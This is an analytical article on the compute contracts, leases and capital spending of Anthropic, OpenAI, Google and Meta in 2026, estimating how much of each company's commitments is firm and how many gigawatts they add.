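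Anthropic can delay some of its payments. It can cover up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, a form of loan from Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest compounds at 9% a year, with no cash payments required along the way, so $1 billion of rent put off for five years would become $1.54 billion.

### The SpaceX agreements

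The first SpaceX agreement, in May, was worth about $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month. Elon Musk wrote that month that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short notice period, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX soon cited the clause when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it should publish the contracts. It answered that it did not depend on them, because either side could leave and other customers would easily take the capacity.

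SpaceX's final prospectus in June put that capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which works out to roughly $5.30 per GPU per hour. The GPU count also casts doubt on the estimate of 0.9 to 1.2 gigawatts, which was based on Volta's and Nscale's prices. Colossus 1 has 220,000 GPUs and a little over 300 megawatts, so at the same power per chip, 325,000 GPUs would need only about 450 megawatts. Newer chips use more power, but probably not twice as much across the whole order, so SpaceX very likely charged much more per gigawatt than Volta and Nscale.

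A high price would fit the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute that Anthropic received in the third quarter. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion from a customer it identifies in its filings only as "Customer B". Bloomberg reported that this is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that neither company makes the connection in its filing, but the two sums are unlikely to be so close by chance.

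The agreements grew to $84.5 billion in the September draft and $120.5 billion in October. Anthropic expects all the capacity by December 2026, when the bill reaches about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the rate in May. The two companies also delayed the first date for giving notice, possibly in exchange for the larger order. Under the June terms, either could have given notice after three months. Now they must wait until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

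These dates limit what Anthropic has to pay. Even if the full rate had applied from October and both agreements ran until the end of May, Anthropic would owe eight months of fees, or about $25 billion. That is about a fifth of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic drops, because its compute is expensive and easy to cancel. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that the cancellation clause threatens Anthropic, because SpaceX could end the agreements if data centers became scarce and then offer the same capacity at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, and that SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Both are right about the contract, but Anthropic is currently short of compute, so SpaceX has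 the stronger position.

### Which part is conditional

On November 2, Anthropic disclosed that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in compute commitments could be terminated by one side or still had conditions to meet. These conditions include the supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, is firm.

Cape Fear Advisors name three of the conditional contracts: $34.9 billion with Lambda, an Nscale contract that news reports valued at $45 billion, and an AMD deal that depends on price, financing and capacity terms the companies still have to settle. These three total about $100 billion at the reported values, so more than half of the conditional sum comes from contracts that Cape Fear Advisors don't identify.

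The $213.8 billion probably doesn't include the SpaceX agreements. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that total by the end of September 2027, but if it kept both SpaceX agreements, the fees for June to September alone would be $12.4 billion. Anthropic also refers to "exercisable" termination rights, and neither side can use SpaceX's termination clause before January.

The firm share therefore depends on how much of the SpaceX spending Anthropic included in the total. If it included all the remaining fees, nearly $90 billion of the "firm" $681.6 billion is cancelable, and the firm share is about two thirds. But the payment schedule suggests that it included only the fees due before it can cancel. At the time, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. Cape Fear Advisors attribute about $45.8 billion of that to longer-term contracts, and $4.3 billion is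 conditional. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what SpaceX would receive up to the earliest cancellation dates, whereas a full year would cost around $35 billion. If Anthropic included only those fees, the firm share is about three quarters, and any later payments to SpaceX would come on top of the $900.9 billion.

The conditional sum will shrink as suppliers meet their conditions or fail to. When a supplier raises the money it needs, Anthropic's conditional commitment becomes firm without Anthropic signing anything new. Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that if the financing runs out, capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue apart from AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX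 competes with those companies for customers, but Anthropic's warning describes the same risk.

### Anthropic Direct

Many of the leases belong to a plan that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that its partners run, instead of buying a finished cloud service. The partners also find the land, power and buildings, although Fortune's headline described Anthropic as setting up "its own data centers". The first of these data centers opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

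The plan lets Anthropic sign for buildings first and choose the chips when it knows more about its needs. Since Claude runs on four families of chips, Anthropic can fill a new site with whichever is available and cheap. Anthropic also intends to replace expensive short-term compute with this capacity as the sites open, and to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell rival models. Forlini reports that Anthropic's rent under five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

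Leasing lets Anthropic take on large obligations with little capital expenditure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, a rate of $964 million a year, and it has $321.4 billion of leases that have not yet begun. Those leases would cost about $16 billion a year if they all ran for 20 years and $64 billion a year if they all ran for five, which is roughly 17 to 67 times its annual spending on property and equipment.

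US accounting rules make these leases easy to overlook. A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the owner hands over the building or the chips. Until then it appears in the notes to the accounts, even if the tenant has no right to cancel. Most of Anthropic's leases will go on its balance sheet over the next two years.

Some of the costs have no fixed limit. Anthropic pays for fuel at sites with their own gas-fired power plants, and the contracts don't cap the price. Some of its 20-year power and building contracts also include yearly increases. Global Data Center Hub adds that Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's electricity payments and has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

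## How much computing has OpenAI committed to buy?

OpenAI has signed about $730 billion of contracts for computing power, and it expects to spend as much as $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030. Outsiders know less about these sums than about Anthropic's, because OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-November 2026. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) compiled the contract total from company announcements and suppliers' filings, which leave out most of the terms that would show how much OpenAI is bound to pay.

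### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

In late October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of capacity at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. The next week he said the commitment covered eight years. The total works out to $47 billion per gigawatt, the same as Foxconn's estimate for building and equipping one, so it looks more like the full cost of 30 gigawatts than a sum of signed contracts. It also relied on non-binding agreements, including a letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts.

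In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate figure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn*). Much of the apparent cut from $1.4 trillion came from the shorter period, which ended in 2030 instead of about 2033. But OpenAI would have had to spend $267 billion a year from 2031 to 2033 to reach the earlier total, so its plans had probably shrunk too.

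In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised its compute spending forecast by 25%, to $750 billion by 2030 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). The New York Times repeated the number in September, citing an unnamed person who said OpenAI was still very short of compute. Later that month, the Financial Times reported a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, from a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal.

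| When OpenAI used the figure | Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Cost of about 30 GW, including non-binding agreements |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 (Wall Street Journal) | About $750 billion | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 (Financial Times) | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

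The $856 billion is 43% more than February's target, but Stan warns that part of the increase may come from a change in definition, since the February figure covered "compute" and the later one "computing power and infrastructure". The $750 billion forecast from the same month as the later figure supports this. OpenAI is unlikely to have had two plans $106 billion apart at once, so the difference is probably infrastructure that the $750 billion excludes. Using the same definition for both months, the increase since February would then be about $150 billion.

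On the broader definition, OpenAI's plans are roughly back to the $1.4 trillion Altman described in 2025. If it spends $856 billion by 2030, it would need to spend about $181 billion a year over the following three years to reach that total.

All the 2026 totals are spending forecasts. OpenAI can lower them without breaking a contract, and it can fall short of them if its suppliers build too slowly.

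### Contracts with a published price

AIStockWire's $730.4 billion counts contracts at face value, including maximums. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $688 billion of it, or 94%.

Oracle's contract is the largest, at about $300 billion. OpenAI has ordered a total of 6 gigawatts from Oracle, most of it still in development, according to 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. If the contract runs for five years, the price is $10 billion per gigawatt-year (300 / (6 × 5)), which is plausible for a full cloud service.

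Oracle's accounts give some evidence that the contract is binding. At the end of August, Oracle had $664 billion of "remaining performance obligations", meaning revenue that customers have contracted for and Oracle has not yet earned, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Companies generally exclude from this measure any part of a contract that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. An earlier total of $638 billion was about $500 billion (363%) higher than a year before, an increase that would be hard to explain without OpenAI. But Oracle reports one sum for all customers, so outsiders can't work out OpenAI's share. Oracle expects only 13% of the $664 billion, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year, according to *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026).

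OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud as part of its restructuring in October 2025. It has not published a timetable or how much capacity it will get, so at Oracle's price the $250 billion could pay for 5 gigawatts for five years or 3 gigawatts for eight.

OpenAI expanded an earlier agreement with Amazon to $138 billion over eight years, an average of about $17 billion a year. The deal includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips. If it covered nothing else, OpenAI would be paying $8.6 billion per gigawatt-year. Any other capacity in the contract would lower that price.

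AIStockWire found no documents showing whether OpenAI can cancel these three contracts. Outsiders therefore can't divide the $688 billion into firm and terminable parts, as they can with most of Anthropic's obligations. AIStockWire points out that the missing information doesn't mean OpenAI can cancel.

OpenAI can partly cancel the other $42.4 billion, which is for CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras. CoreWeave's share is up to $22.4 billion, but that ceiling doesn't guarantee it any particular revenue, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The remaining $20 billion is for Cerebras.

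AIStockWire's total doesn't include OpenAI's newest contract. On November 16, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first capacity should open in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Neither company disclosed the price. At the $12.5 billion to $16.7 billion per gigawatt-year that Anthropic pays Volta, Nscale and Lambda, the contract would be worth $34 billion to $46 billion, though AMD's chips may be cheaper than the Nvidia chips in those deals.

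| Supplier | Value | Capacity and length | What is firm, capped or undisclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300B | 6 GW | Cancellation terms undisclosed | AIStockWire, 鲍 and 张 |
| Microsoft | $250B | Undisclosed | Timetable and cancellation terms undisclosed | AIStockWire, 鲍 and 张 |
| Amazon | $138B | 8 years, including 2 GW of Trainium | Cancellation terms undisclosed | AIStockWire, 鲍 and 张 |
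| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4B | – | A ceiling, and partly cancelable | AIStockWire, 杨 |
| Cerebras | About $20B | – | Partly cancelable | AIStockWire |
| TensorWave | Undisclosed | 457 MW for 6 years | Price and sites undisclosed | Dina |

### Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with the chip companies Nvidia (10 gigawatts), AMD (6 gigawatts) and Broadcom (10 gigawatts). The companies gave the size of the deals in power and did not give a total price. AMD had signed a definitive agreement, but Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent, and Broadcom's plan to install the hardware was based on a term sheet, an outline that the parties usually have to turn into a contract.

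Many of these 26 gigawatts probably overlap with the cloud contracts. TensorWave's 457 megawatts, for example, make up about 8% of the AMD agreement. Most of the other sites for AMD's chips are still unknown, since TensorWave is the first specialist cloud company the partners have named.

In its 2027 fiscal year, Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip, which the two companies developed together. That is 13% of the amount they announced. 鲍 and 张 report that Broadcom expects the availability of land, power and finished buildings to determine when the capacity opens.

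### The Ohio leases with SoftBank's SB Energy

OpenAI's biggest site belongs to SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease of about 8 gigawatts of IT power at the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, which will use only Nvidia hardware.

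OpenAI will start paying only when SB Energy completes capacity and makes it available. The project also depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. The leases have therefore not yet commenced, and the commitment is in practice conditional. OpenAI signed 17 leases for the campus, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, so payments on some could begin years before others.

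OpenAI hasn't published the rent, but SB Energy's prospectus allows a rough estimate. Latitude Media (2026) found a backlog of $439 billion in the filing, $430 billion of it from data centers. Quartr puts the contracted capacity at 8.8 gigawatts of IT power, 8 of them in Ohio. If all the leases run for 20 years, SB Energy would receive $430 billion / (8.8 gigawatts × 20 years), or about $2.4 billion per gigawatt-year. That covers the building but not the chips, because SB Energy's customers supply their own servers and semiconductors, according to Quartr.

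At that rate, the Ohio rent would come to about $390 billion over 20 years, more than the Oracle contract. AIStockWire leaves the rent out of the $730.4 billion and lists data center leases separately to avoid counting the same capacity twice. Its total for all companies' signed leases is only $201 billion, so that total can't include SB Energy's whole backlog. Cape Fear Advisors quotes SB Energy describing the backlog as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions", and SB Energy expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months.

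The chips will cost extra. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so filling the campus once would cost about $208 billion. The equipment will need replacing several times in 20 years.

Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent. According to a securities filing quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, Nvidia will pay if OpenAI misses payments or defaults through insolvency. SB Energy would then look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would make up any shortfall against a guaranteed minimum value. Nvidia could also take over the lease. Its payments are capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, about half of the likely rent on that capacity. OpenAI has to repay whatever Nvidia pays, so the guarantee protects SB Energy and its lenders but doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes.

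Deutscher (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, writes that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI scraps the lease and no other tenant appears. Nvidia's promise is narrower in the filing, where its obligation ends if OpenAI terminates a lease "in accordance with its terms". That wording also suggests that OpenAI has some right to leave, though the published terms don't specify when.

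Nvidia has only an option to extend its support to the other half of the campus, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). The first 4.25 gigawatts are therefore considerably more certain than the rest.

### Bernstein's estimate of $614 billion

On November 9, 杨 reported an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, of what OpenAI's disclosed deals will cost each year. Moerdler included every contract he could identify, assumed that each would run as planned, and recorded the costs as the capacity opens. He estimates that the total will reach $614 billion by 2030 and that annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031.

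Moerdler lists the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts at the values given above and says that such contracts usually run for five to eight years. The listed contracts and CoreWeave's maximum add up to $710.4 billion. His total reaches $798 billion by the end of 2031, so he must also have assigned prices to other agreements, probably including some that the companies announced only in gigawatts. If the prices he assumed are wrong, his estimate could be too high or too low even if every project finishes on time.

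Moerdler warns that delays, cancellations and changes in hardware orders would reduce or postpone the spending. He also stresses that OpenAI doesn't owe the money yet, because suppliers bill it as they deliver each stage of capacity. The $614 billion is therefore a forecast of what the contracts will cost if they proceed as planned, whereas Anthropic's cloud contracts set minimum payments. The drop after the peak probably reflects expiring contracts, as with Anthropic's payments.

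The estimate is $136 billion below OpenAI's forecast of $750 billion and $242 billion below the $856 billion. OpenAI may fill the gap with deals it hasn't announced or hasn't signed. TensorWave's contract, announced a week after the estimate, will cover a small part of the gap.

Moerdler sees little near-term risk that the large cloud companies will lose their contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026), he is more worried about companies that specialize in renting out compute, because they depend on expensive financing and on demand staying high once the shortage eases.

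### The goal of 30 gigawatts

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, and in April 2026 it told investors to expect 30 gigawatts by 2030. To reach that, it would have to increase its capacity by about 74% a year, doubling it every 15 months.

The capacity goal is reasonably consistent with the spending forecast of $856 billion. If capacity grows at a steady 74% a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, OpenAI will use about 51 gigawatt-years, at an average price of $16.8 billion each. If it instead adds the same number of gigawatts every year, it will use about 80, at $10.7 billion each. Both prices are within or close to the range Anthropic pays for full service, though at the lower price OpenAI would need to get most of its compute from large suppliers such as Oracle and Amazon.

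It is less clear whether anyone can build that much in time. OpenAI's main building program is Stargate, which it announced with Oracle and SoftBank at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion investment. That sum overlaps with the Oracle and SB Energy deals, so it isn't a further commitment. 李 reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元* that OpenAI has since taken over more of the planning and design itself, and that it left some projects in Britain and Norway and paused an expansion of its flagship Texas campus.

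The 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico, where OpenAI will use chips that Oracle owns, may open late. In July, ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a possible delay of one or two years because of problems supplying gas to the campus's fuel cells. Oracle warned its partners in September that power might arrive late but kept its opening schedule, according to iNews24 (2026), citing the Financial Times. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated the same month, lists the site as under construction and projects computing capacity equal to 5.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2028. A delay of a year or more would make that projection too high.

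SB Energy had no data center in operation when it filed its prospectus. It is building one in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI puts the site's capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, while SB Energy reports 753 megawatts of IT power. Cooling and other overheads probably explain most of the difference. SB Energy expects its first lease revenue in late 2026.

Construction in Ohio had not started at the time of the filing. The first 800 megawatts there should open in 2028 and draw mostly on the existing grid, but the rest needs new power plants. An affiliate of SoftBank is developing a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant next to the campus, but Latitude Media found that the plant had no financing or construction contract. SB Energy, which also needs money, postponed its share sale in September because investors would not accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

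OpenAI is planning a 3.2-gigawatt data center near the Georgia coast, with the first few hundred megawatts due in 2028 and the last in 2032. 李 puts the full cost at more than $30 billion, or about $9.4 billion per gigawatt, which is too little to include chips. OpenAI has promised the county it will spend $20 billion of that in return for tax breaks, and is looking for partners to help finance and develop the site. In August, Georgia Power delayed the start of its 25-year contract to supply the site after state regulators signaled they would object to the terms, according to Skibell (2026), *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*.

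| Site | Planned capacity | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship campus, Texas | – | OpenAI paused an expansion | 李 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW (753 MW of IT power) | Under construction | OpenAI, Quartr |
| New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Under construction, with a possible power delay | ServerNews, Epoch AI |
| Pike County, Ohio | 8 GW of IT power | Leased but not under construction in September; first 800 MW due in 2028 | OpenAI, Latitude Media |
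| Georgia | 3.2 GW | Power contract delayed in August; first capacity due in 2028 | Skibell, 李 |

OpenAI's identified capacity falls well short of 30 gigawatts. Oracle's 6 gigawatts, SB Energy's 8.8, Georgia's 3.2, Amazon's 2 and TensorWave's 0.5 add up to 20.5, though some of these figures measure IT power and others site power. The Ohio and Georgia sites will not be complete until 2032. If both grow at an even pace from 2028, about 5 of their 11.2 gigawatts will be unfinished at the end of 2030. OpenAI would have to get the remaining 14 or 15 gigawatts from its existing capacity, Microsoft, smaller suppliers and unannounced sites. At Oracle's price, the whole Microsoft contract would supply only 3 to 5 gigawatts.

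Politics could slow construction further. Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after campaigning for limits on data centers, and that voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. OpenAI responded by promising financial guarantees to protect other electricity customers if it cancels or delays a project, which would make it more expensive to abandon a site. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported on November 6 that the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC the same day that it would keep expanding in the United States.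 Both reports can be true, since OpenAI could continue with every site and still have less capacity in 2027 than it had planned.

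## How much are Google, Meta and xAI building?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. Both own much of the capacity they use, so this capital spending is a better guide to their size than the contract totals used for Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI, now part of SpaceX, also owns its data centers but rents a large part of them to Anthropic.

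Capital expenditure leaves out chips that a company has ordered but not received, and most of the rent on other companies' buildings. Companies report these in the notes to their accounts, as purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon don't all count purchase commitments the same way. Adding commitments to future capital expenditure would count some spending twice, because a server on order is a commitment today and becomes capital expenditure when it arrives.

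### Google's spending

Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on capital expenditures in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). It spent $91.4 billion in 2025 and first forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, according to *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. Alphabet has since raised that forecast twice. When it set the current range in July, it planned to spend about 60% of the money on servers and 40% on data centers and networking, according to S&P Global (2026).

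Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). That brought its total for the first nine months to $132 billion. To meet its forecast, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 23% more than in the third. Its businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover this spending, which was 121% of operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares.

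Alphabet hasn't published a spending range for 2027. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, writes that spending should reach $300 billion that year but doesn't say whose forecast this is. It is probably what analysts expect, because management said in July only that spending would rise further, and the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has put off the details until the fourth quarter.

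Alphabet's orders are growing even faster than its spending. It had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). Three months later it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, plus $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). If the two commitment figures use the same definition, commitments rose by $113 billion in a quarter when Alphabet spent $51 billion on property and equipment. The commitments aren't all for AI, since they include video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity.

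### How many gigawatts Google has

Alphabet reports its building in dollars, so outsiders have to estimate its capacity, for example from its electricity use. Google reported that its data centers used about 30.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 3.5 gigawatts. That covers Search, YouTube, Gmail and all its other services as well as AI.

Alphabet spent about $223 billion from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, so that would pay for almost 6 gigawatts. Google may have added less, because some of the money went into unfinished buildings and replacing old servers, or more, because it designs its own TPUs and avoids Nvidia's profit margin on them. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the spending forecast for 2026 alone would pay for about 5.3 gigawatts, and $300 billion in 2027 would pay for nearly 8 more.

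Google is also securing power for later sites. In December 2025, Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of energy projects and data centers, for $4.75 billion. Alphabet said at the time that Intersect would have 10.8 gigawatts of power online or in development by 2028. Projects in development may never open, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on Intersect's capacity by that date.

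Google is also expanding through buildings that it neither owns nor rents. At the end of September, Alphabet was guaranteeing $48.0 billion of other companies' data center leases, up from $16.9 billion in December 2025, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. If a tenant defaults, Google pays the rent and takes over the space. Since 2025, Google has given such guarantees for sites leased by Fluidstack, the firm that sublets buildings to Anthropic. That capacity therefore counts toward Anthropic's total for now, but some of it would pass to Google if Fluidstack defaulted.

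### Gemini or the cloud customers?

Google uses its chips to develop and run its Gemini models, and it also rents the chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that just over half of the company's machine-learning compute that year would go to its cloud business. That leaves slightly less than half for training Gemini, research, and the AI in Search, YouTube and advertising.

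Gemini's share is larger than that split suggests, because cloud customers use Gemini too. Over the past year, more than 2,600 customers each used at least 100 billion tokens on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, and about 75 of them used at least 10 trillion, Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These minimums add up to about a quadrillion tokens:

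75 × 10 trillion + 2,525 × 0.1 trillion ≈ 1,000 trillion

The actual number is higher, perhaps much higher, because each customer is counted only at its threshold. So part of the cloud half also runs Gemini, and Google earns money from it directly.

The split also leaves out TPUs outside Google's data centers. Google used to offer TPUs only through its own cloud. It now supplies complete TPU systems for customers' own buildings and offers TPUs through Oracle and Crux AI, an AI infrastructure company, according to Haranas. Google holds a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture whose contract with Google is worth $16.8 billion. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, counts more than 100 "significant" TPU customers.

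Companies normally record systems made for sale as inventory, not capital expenditure. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. The company didn't explain the increase, but the most likely cause is TPU systems waiting for delivery. If so, Google's capital expenditure understates how many TPUs it is having made.

Anthropic is the largest TPU customer whose contract is public. As of early November, it had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google Cloud, equal to about 21% of the $567.7 billion of future revenue that Alphabet had under contract at the end of September. Of the five gigawatts in the April deal, about 3.5 come through Broadcom rather than Google's own data centers, which leaves about 1.5 for Google's cloud. The October 2025 deal adds a little over one gigawatt, some of which may also be outside Google's data centers.

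Google's own data centers will supply Anthropic with roughly 2.5 gigawatts over several years. Google's 2026 budget can buy 5.3 gigawatts. If slightly less than half of that is for its own products and research, Google keeps about 2.5 gigawatts from a single year's spending. The comparison is rough because not all the equipment is for AI, but it suggests that selling to Anthropic hasn't left Google's own researchers with little computing power.

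### Meta's spending and leases

Meta has no cloud business on Google's scale, so most of its capacity serves its own products. On Meta's October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that 3.64 billion people use its apps every day and that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, its personal agent, in a month and a half. About a quarter of them use it on any given day, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta also trains frontier models and released its first, Muse Wonder, in October.

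Meta forecast capital expenditure of $70 billion to $72 billion for 2025, Newsday reported, and its forecast for 2026 is about twice as high. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, then raised the lower end of its full-year forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion. Meta's figure includes repayments on finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in installments (Meta, 2026), while Alphabet's covers only purchases of property and equipment. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, $140 billion would pay for about 3.7 gigawatts.

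Meta's notes show a much bigger expansion. It disclosed about $825 billion of future commitments in its October 22 quarterly report, up from about $700 billion in July, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). The total consists of $454.5 billion of non-cancelable purchases, $355.7 billion of leases on data centers and energy facilities that start between 2026 and 2036, and up to $14.7 billion of cloud services.

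| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | $51.4B | $34.9B |
| Forecast for all of 2026 | $195B–$205B | $135B–$145B |
| Purchase commitments, end of September | $924.4B | $454.5B |
| Leases not yet started, end of September | $130.5B | $355.7B |

Meta spends less than Alphabet but has 2.7 times as much in leases that haven't started, so its capital expenditure leaves out more of its future capacity than Alphabet's does. Between the end of March and the end of September, Meta's leases and purchase commitments rose by $390 billion, while its capital expenditure was $66 billion.

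*Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) calls the $454.5 billion "AI commitments", but 金融界 notes that the sum also covers making virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. Those products are unlikely to account for most of the increase, since Meta is moving money out of its virtual reality business to help pay for AI.

Meta has to pay about $121.4 billion under these contracts in 2027, up from the $81.7 billion it was committed to pay that year as of three months earlier.

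### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's two best-known sites are Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said Prometheus would have one gigawatt of capacity and open in 2026, and Hyperion would grow to as much as five gigawatts over several years. In November 2025, Epoch AI used permits and satellite images to forecast that Prometheus would reach one gigawatt around May 2026. Large sites often run late, so the forecast isn't proof that the full gigawatt is in use.

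Hyperion is further off. Meta has said the campus should pass two gigawatts by 2030. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators approved three gas-fired power plants for it, with a combined capacity of almost 2.3 gigawatts. These would power the first stage, but the full five-gigawatt campus needs considerably more.

Most of the money for Hyperion's buildings came from outside Meta. In October 2025, Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Funds that Blue Owl manages own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, bond investors lent most of the rest, and Meta received about $3 billion for what it had already built.

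Meta will rent the whole campus from the venture for an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Bond investors would normally want a longer commitment, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, it has to make up the difference, up to a cap. Meta can leave Hyperion more easily than Anthropic can leave its chip leases, but doing so could still be expensive.

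The venture's $27 billion cost is consistent with the first stage of the plan. It would pay for about 2.3 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, building and utility works. The servers would cost another $59 billion, which Meta has to pay itself and will record as capital expenditure as they arrive. Because the venture owns the buildings, a comparison based on capital expenditure leaves out almost a third of the cost of Hyperion's first stage.

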